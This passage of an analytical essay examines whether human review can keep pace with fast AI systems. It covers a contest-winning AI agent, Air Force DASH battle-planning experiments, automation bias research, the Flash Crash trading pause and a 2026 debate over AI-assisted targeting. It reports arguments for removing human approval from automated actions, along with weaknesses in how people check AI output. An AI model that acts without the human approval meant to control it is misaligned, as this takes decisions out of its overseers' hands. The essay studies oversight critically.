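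The rules did not equalise computing power. OpenAI's system had no internet access in the algorithm final, but it used a harness that increased the amount of computation. The Decoder doesn't report how much computation the system used. The contest therefore shows what the whole system could do in seven hours, but not how efficiently it worked.

Sakana AI's agent beat 804 people in a four-hour contest in December 2025. The task was a planning problem in which contestants had to write a program that decides, over 500 steps, when to buy and improve machines that make apples and machines that make other machines. Sakana AI reported that the agent made 4,773 calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, or about 20 a minute, at a total cost of about $1,300.

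The agent's winning program first built a complete plan by a simple rule, then repeatedly changed the plan and kept promising versions. It sometimes rebuilt a large part at once, which helped it escape plans that no small change could improve. It also gave machines some value before they started working, which improved its estimates because a machine that produces nothing now may be essential later. The contest's author, Hiroomi Nochide, thought people still reasoned more accurately about the simple rule, but nobody could match the agent's number of trials.

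One win can make a system that enters many contests look better than it is. Across all its contests, the agent's estimated rating placed it only 66th among active human competitors.

### DASH-2 and the 400-fold figure

Military staff often have only minutes to plan. The US Air Force has compared them with AI tools in experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In DASH-2, held in July 2025, six companies and a team of Air Force programmers had two weeks to build tools for one kind of decision, which weapons to use against an identified target.

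Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports figures given by Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force. Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The time per plan was therefore

people: 16 × 60 / 3 = 320 seconds

AI tools: 8 / 10 = 0.8 seconds,

and 320 / 0.8 = 400. This figure gives the tools credit for producing more plans, but a commander usually carries out only one. If we ignore the number of plans and compare 16 minutes with eight seconds, the tools were 120 times as fast.

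Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave a much lower figure. He says in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that the machines made recommendations 16 times as fast and produced 30 times as many solutions. The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), says the final demonstrations compared people working alone with people using the tools. The figure of 16 may therefore include the time people took to read a recommendation and choose, which would make it more useful to a commander.

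The Department of War described the tools' accuracy as "on par with human performance". General Claude said that the tools' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Some failed to use the right sensor for the weather, for example, which is a hard mistake to notice. Both statements can be true, since people also produce plans that won't work. But at the same error rate, a planner that produces 30 times as many plans also produces 30 times as many bad ones.

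In one company's case, about 70% of the recommendations were valid. Ohlund predicted that a single correction to the program would have raised this to more than 90%, but people in the experiment used the uncorrected version.

### DASH-3 and the best tool

DASH-3 followed in September 2025 with American, Canadian and British staff and a wider range of problems, including planning an air strike and protecting a drifting Navy ship. In the Air Force's results, as given in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%.

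The 97% belongs to the best of the tools that seven teams built, while the 48% describes people in general. Whichever tool comes top does so partly by luck. If all seven tools were exactly as good as people, and judges assessed 30 plans from each, the best tool would score about 60% on average. Luck on this scale cannot explain 97%, so the best tool probably was better than the staff at this task. But we can't tell from this result how an average tool compares with an average team, or the best tool with the best team.

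Henley also doesn't report how many plans the judges assessed, how the other tools did, what made a plan viable, or whether the judges knew which plans came from people, which makes the scores hard to judge. The speeds are unclear too. Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that the tools were up to 90% faster, but cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves nearly two minutes. That doesn't match plans produced in under a minute, unless the two figures measure different things.

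Ohlund said in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the staff's normal training and put the staff under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Fire commanders can decide quickly because they recognise familiar situations, and the staff in this experiment were denied much of that advantage.

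The people and the AI tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of missiles and jammers. People often forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure. The company behind the 97% tool had rewritten the text and reorganised the tables so that the program could use them, without changing the information. The tool's time of less than a minute does not include the hours programmers spent on this work. That omission matters more if the data change during a battle than if the Air Force can prepare its data once and reuse them many times.

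The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so staff added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. General Claude's example of an error in DASH-2 involved sensors and weather, so the 97% score in DASH-3 doesn't show that developers have solved that problem.

Producing plans is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how staff reach a plan they can carry out. A follow-up experiment in May 2026 linked three tools that identified objects, matched weapons to them and produced plans. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Captain Adam Sochia says that a team that had needed nearly an hour for one assignment could complete five or six in that time with the tools. This gain is smaller than 400-fold but more realistic, because it includes the work people still had to do. However, it is one person's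 account, the team had also had a week to practise, and the Air Force was still analysing the data. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes another event in September that examined staff workload, but gives no figures for speed or quality.

### The time left for checking

Two companies in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour. A person who spent one minute on each option would need more than 100 hours to check one company's output. If only 70% were valid, about 1,800 would not work.

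Nobody has to check every option, because the tools ranked them by how well they fitted the commander's intentions. A person could review the top three for each problem, 60 in total, in an hour. If 70% of options are valid and their errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the three is valid. But a tool that doesn't account for the weather will probably make the same mistake in all three. The person also has to recognise which option is sound, and a better one may be ranked below the top three.

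A planner could save time by having software check the options first. VAL checked the language models' PDDL plans by testing every action against exact rules. Software can check in the same way whether an aircraft has enough fuel, but it needs much more information to judge whether a strike would make a neighbouring country enter the war.

### Relying on automated advice

People who have a reliable aid may stop looking for its mistakes, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, those students missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time,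 even though their instruments contradicted it.

Those students had several tasks at once, but the experiment did not vary how much time they had. Rice and Keller varied the time in *Automation Reliance Under Time Pressure* (2009), where people searched aerial photographs for tanks with the help of an automated aid. People relied on the aid more when they had to hurry, which helped them when the aid was reliable.

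People can sensibly rely more on advice when they have less time. Suppose a decision aid is right 75% of the time, and a person is right 85% of the time with ten minutes to think but only 60% with ten seconds. When they disagree, the person should usually trust their own judgement if they have ten minutes and the aid if they have ten seconds. But a ten-second review adds little protection against the aid's mistakes.

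Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger, because the experts moved further towards the wrong advice.

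Time pressure therefore doesn't always make people accept more bad advice, and the effect probably depends on the task and on how well people can check the advice. None of these experiments involved military plans, but they do show that a person's approval of a recommendation doesn't prove that anyone checked it. An experiment could directly measure how well reviewers check plans by including some with known faults and counting how many of those they reject.

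### The five-second pause in the Flash Crash

Machines in financial markets can act faster than people can follow. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered most of their losses within about half an hour. An investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced much of the crash to a program that was selling 75,000 contracts whose value depended on the S&P 500 share index.

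The program sold at a rate tied to trading volume, without regard to price or time. Fast automated traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster. The price of the contracts fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. During the pause, selling pressure eased somewhat and more buyers appeared. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, although the selling program continued for several more minutes.

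Five seconds is far too short for people to investigate a market crash. If the pause worked, it did so by interrupting a cycle in which each program's action triggered the next. People had used their judgement much earlier, when they decided what kind of price movement should stop trading. We can't be sure that the pause caused the recovery, since nobody knows what would have happened without it. Many individual shares kept falling after the contracts had begun to recover, and some traded for as little as a cent.

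Regulators later introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too sharply. These pauses work because an exchange can stop everyone from trading at once. In a war, one side can pause its own systems but can't make the other side wait.

### The 2026 debate over AI-assisted targeting

This difference between markets and war is central to a debate that grew in 2026 after the war between the United States and Iran. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir and running Anthropic's Claude, helped generate and rank targets in that war. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of targeting decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

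War on the Rocks cites a rate of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, which it says leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. That figure holds only if one group of people reviews every strike in turn. Fifty groups working in parallel would have 72 minutes for each strike. Staff can also examine some targets long before a strike. The strike rate alone therefore doesn't show how much time reviewers had, though a high rate is a reason to ask.

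An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues for removing human delay, because a system can't act faster than a person can decide if that person has to approve each action. It says an opponent that lets its machines act alone could therefore gain a decisive advantage. The article considers this case easiest to make for cyber defence, where a mistake is less likely to kill anyone, and doesn't argue for removing people everywhere.

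Its main evidence is the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the announcement of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. The tracker's forecast of one minute by 2028 is an extrapolation.

A review is worth its delay if it removes more risk than the delay adds. Suppose an AI system proposes a repair for a software flaw, with a 5% chance that the repair would cause a serious failure. A 30-minute review that catches four in five such failures would reduce that risk by four percentage points. If attacks arrive at random after an average of 24 hours, the delay adds about a 2% risk of an equally serious attack, so the review is worthwhile. If the average is one hour, the added risk is 39%, and the repair should go ahead at once. However, the Zero Day Clock measures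 the time to the first attack anywhere, so the risk to any one organisation is usually lower.

The Cipher Brief also argues that having a person repeat all of an AI system's work removes much of the benefit of using the system, and that any lighter review removes much of the benefit of having a reviewer. But checking a plan can take much less work than producing it, and a reviewer can concentrate on the points where a mistake is most likely or would do the most harm.

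The War on the Rocks commentary agrees that existing reviews can't keep up with AI-assisted targeting, but proposes redesigning them. In British practice, a legal adviser says whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser says whether it would be wise. In the commentary's hypothetical example, an enemy commander is a lawful target but is secretly discussing a ceasefire. Striking would probably end the talks, but the commander is about to move and may disappear. A targeting tool could find the commander within seconds without helping anyone decide whether to strike.

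The commentary proposes using AI to improve the review. A system could find similar past decisions, warn that a strike might offend an ally, or act as a critic that looks for faults in each recommendation. This could give people more useful information in the time they have. But a critic built on the same model or data may overlook the same mistakes. The author acknowledges that reading the critic's objections takes time, and that the system's choice of options can narrow a decision before anyone sees it.

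Both articles are arguments about policy, and neither tests its proposal. People can remove some of the delay and still control the decision if they make part of it in advance, as the Chicago exchange did. The War on the Rocks commentary gives the example of automated air defences, which can fire without human approval, but only within limits that people have already set. This works for a missile that will arrive in seconds, because people can describe the danger beforehand, but much less well in the case of the enemy commander, because whoever wrote the rules is unlikely to have known about the secret talks.
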